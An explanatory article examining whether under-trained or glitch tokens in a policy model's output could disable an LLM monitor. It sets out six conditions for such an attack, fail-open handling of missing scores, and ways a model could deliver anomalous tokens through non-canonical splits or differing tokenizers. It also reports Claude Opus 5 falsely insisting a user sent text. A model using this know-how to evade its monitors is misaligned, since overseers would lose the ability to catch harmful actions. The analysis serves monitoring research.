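# Can rare tokens in a model's output disable the language model that monitors it?

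## Background: tokens, monitors and what the claim requires

A language model reads and writes text as tokens. Each token is a piece of text, anywhere from one byte to a long string, that the model handles as a single numbered item. A program called the tokenizer converts text to token numbers and back, and the model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can read or write. An under-trained token is a vocabulary entry that appeared rarely or never in the model's training text. A glitch token is one on which a model fails simple tests, such as repeating it back, whatever the cause. The term "anomalous token" covers both.

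Companies now use language models to monitor the output of other language models, so this oddity may matter for safety. If the monitored model could write a string that the monitor misreads, the monitor might miss the output it was meant to catch. That claim has several parts, and each needs its own evidence.

### Tokens, vocabularies and embeddings

A vocabulary of whole words would never be complete, because longer texts keep introducing new ones. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give rough counts of 31,000 distinct word forms in Shakespeare's 884,000 words and 2 million in the 440 million words of COCA, a collection of American English. The number of forms grows a little faster than the square root of the length of the text. Models therefore use subwords, pieces that can be combined to spell words that did not appear in their training data.

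Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding (BPE). Gage published it in 1994 as a data compression method, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it to split words. The procedure starts from single characters or, in most current models, single bytes. It counts every neighbouring pair in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, adds that token to the vocabulary, and repeats. The finished vocabulary contains the starting characters or bytes plus one token for each merge.

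An invented sample of thirteen words contains *team* five times, *steam* four times, *sea* three times and *seam* once. The words use five different letters. The most common pair is e + a, which occurs thirteen times, so the first merge makes *ea*. The most common pair is then ea + m, with ten occurrences, followed by t + ea, with nine. Five merges expand the vocabulary from the original five letters to ten entries.

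| Token number | Token | Where it came from | Uses in the encoded sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | letter | 0 |
| 1 | e | letter | 0 |
| 2 | m | letter | 0 |
| 3 | s | letter | 1 |
| 4 | t | letter | 0 |
| 5 | ea | merge 1: e + a | 0 |
| 6 | eam | merge 2: ea + m | 1 |
| 7 | team | merge 3: t + eam | 5 |
| 8 | steam | merge 4: s + team | 4 |
| 9 | sea | merge 5: s + ea | 3 |

To encode a text, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order in which it learned them. The word *steam* goes through four:

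1. s · t · e · a · m becomes s · t · ea · m
2. s · t · ea · m becomes s · t · eam
3. s · t · eam becomes s · team
4. s · team becomes steam

The result is token 8 alone. This is the word's canonical tokenization, the one token sequence that a deterministic tokenizer produces for a given text. Tokens 3 and 7, *s* and *team*, also spell the word, as do three longer sequences. The order of the merges determines which sequence the tokenizer produces. *Seam* always becomes s · eam, never sea · m, because merge 2 has priority over merge 5.

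A model generates tokens one at a time, and the resulting sequence need not be canonical. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that a model gives every token sequence some probability, though usually a small one if the sequence is not canonical. Zheng, Liu and colleagues note in *Broken Tokens?* (2025) that the number of non-canonical sequences for a text grows exponentially with its length.

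Splitting a word into tokens in an unusual way differs from using an unusual token, and models cope with unusual splits fairly well. Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 20 benchmarks, with the questions split at random into smaller tokens than usual. Qwen-2.5 kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1 87.7% and OLMo-2 73.1%. The model that was weakest to begin with lost the most, and all three lost more on multiple-choice questions than on questions with a short free answer. Both patterns matter a little for monitors, which are often small models and often have to answer with only a score. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that the loss also varies by language. These are all losses of accuracy on familiar tokens in unusual combinations, which is a different failure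 from the one people mean when they talk about glitch tokens.

That failure has to do with the model receiving token numbers instead of text. The model uses each number to look up one row of a large table. The row is the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The number 7 doesn't show that token 7 begins with a *t*, so any information the model has about the token must come from training on text that uses it.

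These tables are big. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 50,257 tokens, according to Berglund and van der Merwe's *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (2023). A teaching page called *Tokenization* gives about 248,320 for the far more recent Qwen3.5. A table with 100,000 rows, one per token, and 4,096 numbers in each row holds about 410 million numbers. The output layer, which turns the model's final calculation into a choice of token, adds the same number again, according to the course chapter *Tokenizers*.

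Training changes a token's row in the embedding table mainly when that token appears in the text. In the toy vocabulary, *ea* was the most frequent pair at the first step, but later merges absorbed every instance of it, so it does not appear in the encoded sample. A model trained on this sample would keep the row for *ea* close to its random starting values. Yet the ordinary word *eat*, which is not in the sample, encodes as ea · t, two tokens that are both absent from the training data. Real vocabularies end up with such tokens in several ways, for example when the tokenizer and the model are trained on different text.

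Some vocabulary entries never appear in the encoding of any text. Berglund and van der Merwe give an example with the merges b + c, a + b, c + d and ab + cd, in that order. The string *abcd* never becomes a single token, because b + c is applied first and prevents both *ab* and *cd* from forming. They also show that a merge is used in encoding some text exactly when it is used in encoding its own string. We can therefore check an entry quickly by encoding its text and seeing whether the entry comes back. Merges that BPE learned from a sample always pass, so the entries that fail should be ones that somebody added or altered by other means.

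### Policy models and monitors

The policy model is the model that does the work: it writes the code, runs the commands or answers the customer. The monitor is a language model that reads the policy model's output and returns a verdict or a suspicion score. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, write the score as

s = M(x, T′)

where M is the monitor, x is the user's task and T′ is whatever view of the policy model's actions the monitor gets. A case goes to a human reviewer only if s is greater than a threshold. The developer sets that threshold on harmless cases, so that no more than a chosen share of them, say 5%, would set off an alarm.

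In trusted monitoring, developers assume that the monitor is safe and reliable but don't assume this of the policy model. The trusted model is usually the weaker one. In Ben-Levi and colleagues' experiments, six cheap models read the work of Claude Opus 4.6. Practice is often different. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes it as typical for one frontier agent to monitor another (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI runs a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent over its internal traffic (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026), and Anthropic has Claude assess its own conversations for misuse (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, 2026).

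### Three meanings of "disabled"

Suppose a monitor must return a score from 0 to 100 for a transcript that deserves an 80. The transcript contains an anomalous token. A claim that the token "disables" the monitor could mean any of three things.

The monitor might return no verdict because the program crashes, the model repeats one word until it reaches its output limit, or the model writes a paragraph in which the surrounding software can't find a number. Anyone who counts missing scores can easily notice this kind of failure.

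The monitor might return a wrong verdict, for example a 4, in the right format, with a sensible-looking explanation and no error message. This is the outcome that would help a policy model hide its behaviour, but the token would have to do much more to cause it, pushing the score in one particular direction while leaving the rest of the monitor's behaviour intact.

Alternatively, the monitor might misread one string and still return its score of 80. It might misquote a file name or fail to repeat a word when asked, but the score stands because the rest of the transcript contains the evidence. Demonstrations of glitch tokens usually show this kind of failure, since asking a model to repeat a string is the simplest test. The claim that the verdict also fails needs separate evidence, though it is easy to infer from a failed repetition without noticing.

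Monitors also often give wrong verdicts for reasons unrelated to tokenizers. Ben-Levi and colleagues sorted 1,200 failures of their six monitors on attacks hidden in long system-administration tasks. In 621 the monitor missed the harmful action, and in 34 it found only part of it. In 273 it described the action correctly but accepted an innocent explanation. In the remaining 272 it recognised the attack but scored it too low. So if a monitor errs on a transcript that contains a strange token, the token may not have caused the error. A fair test runs the monitor on the same transcript twice, once with the strange string and once with a harmless string in its place.

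### The six conditions

For a rare token in a policy model's output to put a monitor out of action, and for this to matter, six things have to be true together:

1. The monitor's vocabulary contains anomalous tokens.
2. The policy model can produce text that encodes to them.
3. The text reaches the monitor unchanged.
4. The token upsets the verdict, and not only the reading of one string.
5. The system treats the failed verdict as a pass.
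6. Nothing else notices.

The first condition concerns the monitor's vocabulary and doesn't directly depend on which tokens the policy model learned poorly. If the two models have different tokenizers, a string that is one under-trained token to the monitor may be five familiar tokens to the policy model, which can then write it without special difficulty. If they share a tokenizer, and especially if they are the same model, the policy model would have to produce the token it learned least about.

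The monitor normally receives the policy model's output as plain text, which the monitor's tokenizer encodes again, a step known as retokenization. In the toy vocabulary, a policy model might write *steam* as s · team, but a monitor with the same tokenizer would still receive token 8. Retokenization therefore removes unusual splits, but an unusual string still reaches the monitor unless a program along the way shortens, escapes or rewrites it. The third condition concerns the string. Anthropic's self-assessment is an exception because Claude makes it from the conversation as it already stands in the model's working memory, as Zhang and colleagues explain, so there is no retokenization to remove unusual splits.

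Condition 4 excludes isolated misreadings but leaves both missing and wrong verdicts, which differ under condition 5. A wrong low score always passes, because the software cannot distinguish it from a correct low score. What happens with a missing score depends on the code. The rule "send the case to a reviewer if s is greater than the threshold" doesn't specify what to do when s is absent. In most programming languages, this comparison is false if s is the special value "not a number", so a system that records missing scores that way lets the case through, without anyone having decided that it should. A system that fails closed does the opposite and treats a missing or unreadable verdict as an alarm.

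Some monitors approve or deny actions instead of scoring them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, describes OpenAI's Auto-review, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that would take the coding agent Codex outside its permitted area. If such a system waits for approval before running an action, a monitor that fails to respond blocks the action, and only a mistaken approval does damage.

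The last condition covers everything else that could catch the problem, including a different monitor, a log of malformed answers, ordinary security software, or a person who reads a sample of transcripts. How useful these safeguards are depends on which failure they have to catch. In an illustrative snapshot of Auto-review from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 actions. One more approval would draw no attention there, but one unreadable answer might if such answers are rare and someone counts them.

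### A worked example with invented numbers

The conditions form a chain, and the arithmetic below uses invented figures to show how such a chain behaves. Each figure is the chance that a condition holds for one randomly chosen monitoring system and one attempt against it.

| Condition | Invented probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anomalous tokens in the monitor's vocabulary | 0.95 | 0.95 |
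| 2. Policy model can produce the text | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| 3. Text arrives unchanged | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 4. Token upsets the verdict | 0.05 | 0.019 |
| 5. Failed verdict counts as a pass | 0.60 | 0.0114 |
| 6. Nothing else notices | 0.50 | 0.0057 |

The product is 0.57%, or about one attempt in 175. If new research raised the first condition from 0.95 to 1, the product would rise only to 0.60%. If every condition except the fourth were certain, the product would be 5%, and no discovery about vocabularies, text channels or careless software could raise it further. The product can't exceed the probability of the least likely condition, and more evidence for the conditions that are already likely changes it very little.

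The ceiling holds regardless of how the conditions depend on one another, because they cannot all hold more often than the least likely one does. Multiplying the six figures, however, assumes that the conditions are independent, meaning that learning that one holds does not change the odds of another. This assumption is probably false for real systems.

Conditions 5 and 6 are the clearest case, because a team that forgets to handle missing verdicts is likely to have thin checks elsewhere too. If half of all systems are careful, with a probability of 0.2 for each condition, and half are careless, with 1.0 for condition 5 and 0.8 for condition 6, the averages are 0.6 and 0.5, as in the table. But the chance that both conditions hold is 0.04 in a careful system and 0.8 in a careless one. That averages 0.42, whereas multiplying the table's figures gives 0.30. The total therefore rises from 0.57%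 to 0.80%. The average over all systems is also not much use for assessing one particular monitor, since a careful system faces a risk of about 0.08% per attempt and a careless one about 1.5%, twenty times as much.

Repeated attempts also change the calculation. The 0.05 for condition 4 is the probability for one attempt with one token, and a policy model might make many attempts. If each of 1,000 candidate tokens independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of disrupting the verdict, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To exploit this, the policy model would have to know which token works or try them one after another on a live monitor. A long run of strange strings is what the other checks in condition 6 are most likely to catch, so searching this way raises the fourth probability but lowers the sixth.

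## Under-trained tokens: where they come from and how common they are

The first of the six conditions, that the monitor's vocabulary contains anomalous tokens, is close to settled. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found such tokens in every open model they tested, and Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, found them in ten more. Estimates range from well under 1% of a vocabulary to almost 20%, mostly because researchers count different things.

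### The 2023 discovery

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found these tokens by accident. They were sorting the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary, into clusters of related words, and looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster. The same few odd strings kept turning up across unrelated clusters. One was SolidGoldMagikarp, the username of a frequent commenter in a Reddit forum where people count upwards one number at a time. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the name, it answered "distribute".

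Rumbelow and Watkins then asked a GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand, and ChatGPT could repeat all but 374 of those. They called 133 of the remaining tokens "truly weird", because the models stalled, insulted the user or wrote something unrelated. They called the other 241 "merely confused". These were often pieces of familiar words, and ChatGPT tended to complete the word instead of repeating the piece.

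In their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), GPT-J repeated only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens after three examples of correct copying, but it repeated all 100 English words and all 100 nonsense strings. So a string's strangeness doesn't explain the failures. A nonsense string normally breaks up into short, familiar tokens, while each anomalous string is a single token that may have barely appeared in the model's training data.

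Rumbelow and Watkins guessed at the time that OpenAI might have built the tokenizer using text that it then left out of the model's more carefully chosen training data. Many of the strings looked like they came from online shops, game logs and Reddit threads. By 14 February 2023, OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, though older models still had the problem.

### Kinds of anomalous token

Later work separates several things that the 2023 posts lumped together. The examples below use the toy vocabulary, with a few invented additions.

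| Kind | What defines it | Toy example | Can plain text produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-trained | Rare or absent in the model's training text | *ea*, which later merges absorbed | Yes, for instance in *eat* |
| Unreachable | Encoding its own text gives other tokens | *seat*, if somebody adds it without a merge rule: the text still becomes sea · t | No |
| Special | Somebody defined it by hand, usually as a control marker | A marker for the end of a document | Only if the software lets it through |
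| Partial-character | Holds some but not all of the bytes of a character | The first of the two bytes that encode *é* | Yes, if the tokenizer splits that character |
| Glitch | The model fails a simple test on it | Whichever tokens fail | Usually |

These kinds overlap, but a token of one kind doesn't necessarily belong to another. Unreachable tokens are often untrained. Land and Bartolo found more than 1,400 hand-added emoji tokens in the Command R models that no text could produce and that the models had clearly never learned. But OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has over 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks, and many of those occurred in training. Land and Bartolo trace this partly to a change in the tokenizer software. An unreachable token is harmless to a monitor that receives plain text, whether or not the token was trained.

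Special tokens are less predictable. Developers often reserve them for later use and never train the model on them, but some that should be untrained turn out to be trained, probably because programming guides mention them in ordinary text. The tokenizer of StarCoder2, an open model for code, has no token for one byte value that valid text can contain, so it replaces that byte with the end-of-document marker.

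The distinction between "under-trained" and "glitch" matters most here, because the first describes a token's history and the second a model's behaviour. AI21's Jamba model has a start-of-text marker that clearly occurred in training, but only in the input. In Land and Bartolo's repetition test, the highest probability Jamba gave to writing this marker was about one in 100 million. A model can therefore fail to repeat a token that it reads without trouble. Monitors mostly read, so a failed repetition is only indirect evidence about them. Land and Bartolo also say that some tokens that pass their test still cause errors elsewhere.

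### Why a token goes untrained

Developers usually build the tokenizer first, on a sample of text, and then train the model on a larger and often different collection. A string that is common in the sample but rare in the collection gets its own token, but the model hardly learns it. Several models share a tokenizer but were trained on different text, so comparing them can show this effect. Land and Bartolo tested the roughly 2% of tokens in each vocabulary that seemed most likely to be under-trained.

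| Model | Tokenizer | Model's training text, compared with the tokenizer's | Confirmed under-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | Closer | 67 of 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | Further away | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | Further away | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | Same dataset | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | Different | 178 of 993 |

These models also differ in size and training, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but both tokenizers show the same pattern. SolidGoldMagikarp failed the test in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. Enlarging another developer's tokenizer seems to be even worse. Alibaba's Qwen models extended an OpenAI vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens to more than 150,000, and in Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 tested tokens failed.

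A mismatch between two collections is not the whole story, because a single document can put a string into the vocabulary. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, describe this with a simple threshold. A string t becomes a token if

f_rest(t) + f_D(t) ≥ θ

where f_D(t) is the number of times t occurs in one dataset D, f_rest(t) is the number of times it occurs in the rest of the tokenizer's text, and θ is a cut-off that depends on the size of the vocabulary. A common word passes the cut-off whether or not D is there. A rare string passes only if D repeats it often enough. Real BPE is messier, since each merge changes the counts for later ones, but the model is good enough to be useful: Jain and colleagues used rare tokens to infer which datasets a tokenizer's builders had included, and mostly did so more accurately than the best earlier method.

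StarCoder2's developers published their tokenizer's training data, so Land and Bartolo could trace some of these strings to their source. Several long tokens came from a document that repeated placeholder Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. Another document contained encoded data that looks like random letters. Several Swiss German words came from a source code file that listed solutions to a Wordle game, sorted by dialect.

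Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) show in *From Where Words Come* that under-trained tokens arise even when the tokenizer and the model are trained on text from the same collection. They trained a tokenizer with 32,768 entries on a random 0.25% of their code collection, and then a small model on text from the whole collection. They tested the 646 tokens they most suspected of being under-trained, and 640 were.

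Sampling helps explain how a rare string can get its own token. Suppose a word and a project's private name each occur 2,000 times in the 0.25% sample, but the name occurs in only one file. BPE treats them alike. In the full collection, which is 400 times larger, the word occurs about 800,000 times, but the name still occurs only 2,000 times. Such tokens can also enter the vocabulary early. In Chizhov and colleagues' tokenizer, names from a single PHP project were added within the first 5,000 merges.

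The merging procedure also leaves behind intermediate pieces, like *ea* in the toy vocabulary, that almost never appear alone once the longer token exists. Rumbelow and Watkins had already noticed that many of their strings were nested inside others. Chizhov and colleagues diagrammed the last six levels of merges behind one of StarCoder2's placeholder-Latin tokens and found that many of the pieces were under-trained as well. The phrase also contains a typing error, so the token would be useless even to another project that used the standard Latin text. Ordinary words leave fragments too, such as *trieve* from *retrieve*.

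Some tokens could never have been trained. Many tokenizers give each of the 256 possible byte values a token, but 13 of those values never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, so valid text can't carry them to a monitor. Other tokens are under-trained because of processing mistakes. The Yi model's vocabulary has words with a stray *n* at the front, which Land and Bartolo think came from mishandled line breaks. GPT-2 seems never to have learned the tab or carriage-return characters, which suggests that its training text went through cleaning that users' text doesn't.

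The kinds of under-trained tokens vary widely between models. Chizhov and colleagues classified the 2% of tokens most likely to be under-trained in three vocabularies for code models. In StarCoder2, 44% of these were all or part of a variable or function name, and under 3% were non-Latin. In Qwen2.5 Coder, 93% were non-Latin words or characters. An English-language coding transcript would seldom contain these non-Latin strings by chance, but it might well contain a long variable name.

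### How many there are

Land and Bartolo report that typically 0.1–1% of the vocabulary is severely under-trained. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported 11.9–19.5% for their ten models. The two groups ran different tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that the problem grew in the two years between them.

Land and Bartolo used a strict criterion for under-trained tokens. They gave the model repetitive prompts that make an ordinary token very likely to come next, and confirmed a token as under-trained only if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt. They left out unreachable and partial-character tokens. Tang and colleagues asked the model to repeat each vocabulary entry exactly, spell it out, and count its characters. They counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. They also published counts under two narrower definitions, one based on repetition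 alone and one on repetition and spelling, which can be used to calculate the shares.

| A token counts if the model... | Share of vocabulary across models | Llama 3 or 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| gives it under 1% probability on every repetition prompt (Land and Bartolo) | typically 0.1–1% | 0.4% |
| fails to repeat it exactly (Tang and colleagues) | 6.8–9.6% | 9.1% |
| fails to repeat or spell it (Tang and colleagues) | 9.5–13.8% | 12.9% |
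| fails to repeat, spell or measure it (Tang and colleagues) | 11.9–19.5% | 17.2% |

The last column is the fairest comparison because the two Llama models come from the same family and have vocabularies of the same size, although one is a base model and the other is a later instruction-tuned version. Adding the spelling and length tasks roughly doubles the count. The count differs much more, by a factor of about twenty, between two repetition tests.

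Some of that jump must come from the different criteria for passing. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 30% and the completed word 40%. The token passes under Land and Bartolo's rule but fails in Tang and colleagues' test, where the models always wrote the most likely option. The "merely confused" word fragments of 2023 behave much like this, and one of Tang and colleagues' examples of a glitch token is *infrastructure* without its first three letters. Tokens that Land and Bartolo excluded also add to the total.

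Land and Bartolo's shortlist missed few under-trained tokens in OLMo. When they tested 49,575 of its tokens instead of only the suspicious 2%, the number confirmed rose only from about 175 to 191. But in a vocabulary with more under-trained tokens, a shortlist can limit how many are found. Chizhov and colleagues used the same test, and nearly every token on their list failed it, so the true number in their model may be well above 640.

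The strict figure is the best guide to whether a token can disable a monitor, because it picks out tokens that the model has barely learned. Between 15% and 29% of the tokens in Tang and colleagues' total failed only the length task, and a monitor that miscounts the letters in a word can still judge a transcript. Their repetition-only figure is relevant to a smaller problem, in which a monitor misquotes a file name or a command. The strict figure may be somewhat low, since tokens can pass the test and still cause errors. Even so, condition 1 needs only one token, and 0.1–1% of a vocabulary of 250,000 is 250 to 2,500 tokens.

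There is also reason to doubt that most tokens under the broad definition do much harm. Tang and colleagues found at least one in about 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks, and in 7.6% of the programming problems. Monitors read far longer texts. If a coding transcript were as long as 50 such problems, and each stretch had an independent 7.6% chance of containing one of these tokens, the transcript would have about a 98% chance of containing at least one. Real transcripts are repetitive, so the true figure is probably lower, but monitors must still encounter these tokens all the time. If a typical one could disable a monitor, monitoring of code would hardly work at all.

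### Claude Opus 5 and "see the below"

In July 2026, users of Claude Opus 5 noticed that a short, ordinary-looking message could trigger strange replies. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by a user called Hruss, gives the message as "see the below" followed by a dash. Claude would reply with a long text that read like somebody else's prompt and, if asked about it, insist that the user had sent it. Hruss first thought that other people's messages were leaking, but then settled on the explanation that Claude was acting like a base model, which lacks the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and was continuing an unfinished prompt.

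Replies to the post report mixed results. One person saw the behaviour in about 70% of attempts. Another failed more than 30 times on Anthropic's website, then succeeded through the API with both Opus 5 and Fable. Some thought Anthropic had patched the website. Hruss reports that the message seemed to work on Opus 4.8 too.

Tang and colleagues cite this post as evidence that glitch tokens persist in Claude Opus 5. That reading has some merit. The effect is sudden and looks irrational, and at least one person could reproduce it only after changing the type of dash, a sensitivity one would expect from a faulty token. Outsiders also know little about how Claude's tokenizer splits text.

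The best measurements are of a closely related effect, and they suggest a cause other than under-trained tokens. *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things (2026), reports 649 calls to the model through Amazon's service and 720 through Anthropic's own. A message containing only three dashes often produced an entire story or specification. When sent two dashes, Claude correctly remarked that the message seemed empty. Several other marks that open or divide a document in Markdown, a common formatting language, had the same effect as three dashes, but the HTML code for a dividing line did not. One under-trained token would not explain why several different strings with similar uses have the same effect. These strings are also among the most common on the web, so it would be odd if Claude had hardly seen them.

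The blog's other results fit the idea of an unfinished document. When the message was the start of a file header that broke off after a word, Claude continued from that word. When it was plain prose that broke off in the middle of a word, Claude said in all 12 attempts that the message looked cut off. With no surrounding instructions, three dashes produced documents in 7 to 10 of every 12 attempts. A sentence telling Claude that it was chatting with a user through a messaging interface reduced this to 0 of 24, although "You are a helpful assistant" alone had very little effect.

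"See the below" is probably not a glitch token. It is several ordinary words, nobody in the thread reports that Claude can't repeat them, and there is no evidence that an under-trained token causes the effect. A scan for under-trained tokens would therefore miss it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a monitor safe by checking its vocabulary. A monitor usually has instructions that describe its job, and these may protect it as the messaging sentence did, but neither the thread nor the blog includes a test of the text on a monitor.

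### Other closed models

Tang and colleagues also name GPT-6 and GPT-5 as current models with glitch tokens. For GPT-6 they cite a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum about an endless repetition loop. This is weak evidence, since models also get stuck for other reasons. For example, in one of the Austin's Nerdy Things runs, Opus 5 received a nearly empty message and wrote "Done", "Final" and similar one-word lines well over a hundred times before it recovered. For GPT-5 they cite a post by Lennart Finke on what gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reveals about the company's training data.

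An open model from the same company is a more promising source of candidates, because tokenizers are often shared. Land and Bartolo found candidates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by scanning open models that used the same tokenizer, and every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. GPT-4o had a new, larger vocabulary with its own under-trained tokens, some apparently from Chinese advertisements. For Anthropic's models, they used the tokenizer the company had released for Claude 2. Some of these candidates caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none seemed to affect the Claude 3 models, whose tokenizer had apparently changed.

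A closed model with a BPE tokenizer therefore very probably has under-trained tokens, even if nobody outside the company has published a list of them. But the strings tend to change with the tokenizer, so a list that worked on one monitor may be useless against a newer version with a different tokenizer.

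## Whether a model can write such a token, and what reaches the monitor

Condition 2 is that the policy model can produce text that encodes to an anomalous token, and condition 3 is that this text reaches the monitor unchanged. A model almost never writes a token that its training text lacked, but the policy model can often spell an anomalous token's text with other tokens. This can satisfy condition 2 because the monitor normally receives text rather than the policy model's tokens.

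### Why a model rarely writes an untrained token

Before it writes a token, a model computes an output score for every entry in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax converts the scores to probabilities:

p_i = exp(o_i) / Σ_j exp(o_j)

where o_i is the score of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training raises the probability of whichever token actually comes next in the training text. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) gives the size of the adjustment. The gradient of the training loss is p_k − 1 for the score of the correct token k, and p_i for the score of any other token i. Training moves each score against its gradient, so the correct token's score rises and every other score falls, in proportion to that token's current probability.

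Suppose each of the ten tokens in the toy vocabulary starts with a probability of 10%, and the next token in the sample is *team*. With a step size of 1, applied directly to the scores, the score of *team* rises by 0.9 and the other nine scores fall by 0.1 each. The encoded sample has 14 tokens, and *team* is the correct next token for five of them. *Ea* is never correct, so its score falls at every step. The falls get smaller as its probability drops, but they don't stop. If the other scores stayed the same, the probability of *ea* would be about one in 1,000 after 1,000 steps and about one in a million after a million.

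A real model calculates each score from the token's row in the output layer and the model's current internal state. Land and Bartolo point out that all untrained tokens receive similar updates, so their rows end up pointing in a similar direction. The model can then learn one constant signal that gives all of them strongly negative scores. *To See the Unseen* (2026) reports this pattern in Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 99 deliberately unused tokens. The average cosine similarity between these tokens' embeddings (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) ranged from 0.29 to 0.79 across the pretrained models, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for ordinary tokens. In GPT-2, part of each token's score is a fixed offset that doesn't depend on the input. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that tokens with more negative offsets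 tend to have lower probabilities.

Many models have separate tables for reading and writing tokens. In these models, the updates that lower an untrained token's output score barely change its input row. A model can therefore learn to strongly avoid writing a token without learning anything about how to read it.

Even a few appearances in the training text limit the decline. The upward and downward adjustments balance when a token's average probability equals its frequency. A username that makes up one in 10 million training tokens should therefore end up with about that average probability, mostly concentrated in the few contexts where it belongs. Further training can also bring a neglected token into use. In *To See the Unseen*, a small Gemma 3 model learned to solve logic problems that used 80 of the 99 unused tokens as symbols, but it took about 5,000 training steps to reach 90% accuracy,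 compared with fewer than 500 when the symbols were adjectives or letters.

### Text and token numbers

A low output score makes it hard for the policy model to write one particular token. Condition 2 only requires text that the monitor will encode to that token. This is easier because, as *FragToken* (2026) explains, encoding applies the tokenizer's merge rules, but decoding just joins the tokens' bytes.

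Suppose a policy model uses the toy vocabulary, and its training text also included plenty of words such as *set* and *mat*, so it is well trained on the single-letter tokens, but token 5, *ea*, never appeared in its training. It could still write *eat* with three familiar tokens, e · a · t. The software joins them into the text *eat*. A monitor with the same tokenizer then applies the first merge and receives ea · t, which includes token 5 even though the policy model never wrote it.

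The sequence e · a · t is not canonical, and models usually don't write such sequences. How often they do depends heavily on the task. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, measured this in two open models using short texts from Wikipedia.

| Task | Non-canonical outputs, Llama 3.1 8B | Non-canonical outputs, Qwen2.5 7B |
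|---|---|---|
| Rephrase English text | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Correct typing errors in English text | 5.5% | 8.6% |
| Translate English into Turkish | 27.6% | 44.4% |

The models made this error more often when the text contained unusual strings, and most strings that have their own under-trained token are unusual. These figures show that even a monitor with the policy model's own tokenizer will regularly read tokens that the policy model didn't write. They don't measure how often the re-encoded text contained an under-trained token, which must happen much less often.

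Non-canonical splits also tend to repeat. When GPT-4o mini translated longer texts into German and split a word in a non-canonical way, it split every later occurrence the same way in 88% of cases. Chatzi and colleagues also prove that once a BPE sequence is non-canonical, no later token can make it canonical again. This probably helps explain why longer outputs are less often canonical, as *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) reports. A coding transcript can be many thousands of tokens long, so it will often contain at least one non-canonical split.

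### Shared tokenizers, different tokenizers and direct token numbers

How hard it is to get an under-trained token to the monitor depends on how the two models are connected.

| Connection | What the policy model must write for the monitor to read token 5 | Do unusual splits survive? | Can unreachable tokens arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, same tokenizer | *eat*, but with tokens other than *ea* if it never learned *ea* | No | No |
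| Text, different tokenizers | *eat*, often in tokens it knows well | No | No |
| Token numbers, same vocabulary | Token 5 itself | Yes | Yes |

A rare token reaches the monitor most easily when the policy model and the monitor use different tokenizers. Suppose the policy model's tokenizer has the merges a + t and e + at, so it encodes *eat* as a single token, which the model has seen many times. When the policy model writes that token, the monitor's tokenizer splits the same text into ea · t. No check on the policy model's own tokens would find a problem.

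If the policy model and the monitor share a tokenizer, the string becomes the same under-trained token when it appears in the policy model's input, and the policy model may be unable to spell it. This is why the 2023 models failed to repeat such strings. To write the string, the policy model has to build it from other tokens, as with e · a · t.

A developer could rule that out with what Chatzi and colleagues call canonical generation, which blocks any next token that would make the sequence non-canonical. In their tests on German text, it had little effect on speed and lowered translation scores only slightly, from 0.72 to 0.70 for Llama and from 0.73 to 0.71 for Qwen. If the monitor shared the policy model's tokenizer, it would then read almost exactly the tokens the policy model wrote, and the low output scores would protect it. They wouldn't protect it from strings that enter the transcript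 another way, for example when the policy model runs a command that prints a file.

Some systems pass on the token numbers themselves. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes an option in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, that returns the exact numbers along with the text. LMSYS (2026) describes a similar principle called "token-in-token-out". Both are meant for training agents on exactly the tokens they produced. Commercial services often don't offer this. Chatzi and colleagues found that the interfaces for GPT-5 mini, Gemini and Claude returned only the text and a count of tokens. A monitor that reads the output of another company's model will therefore usually have to work from text.

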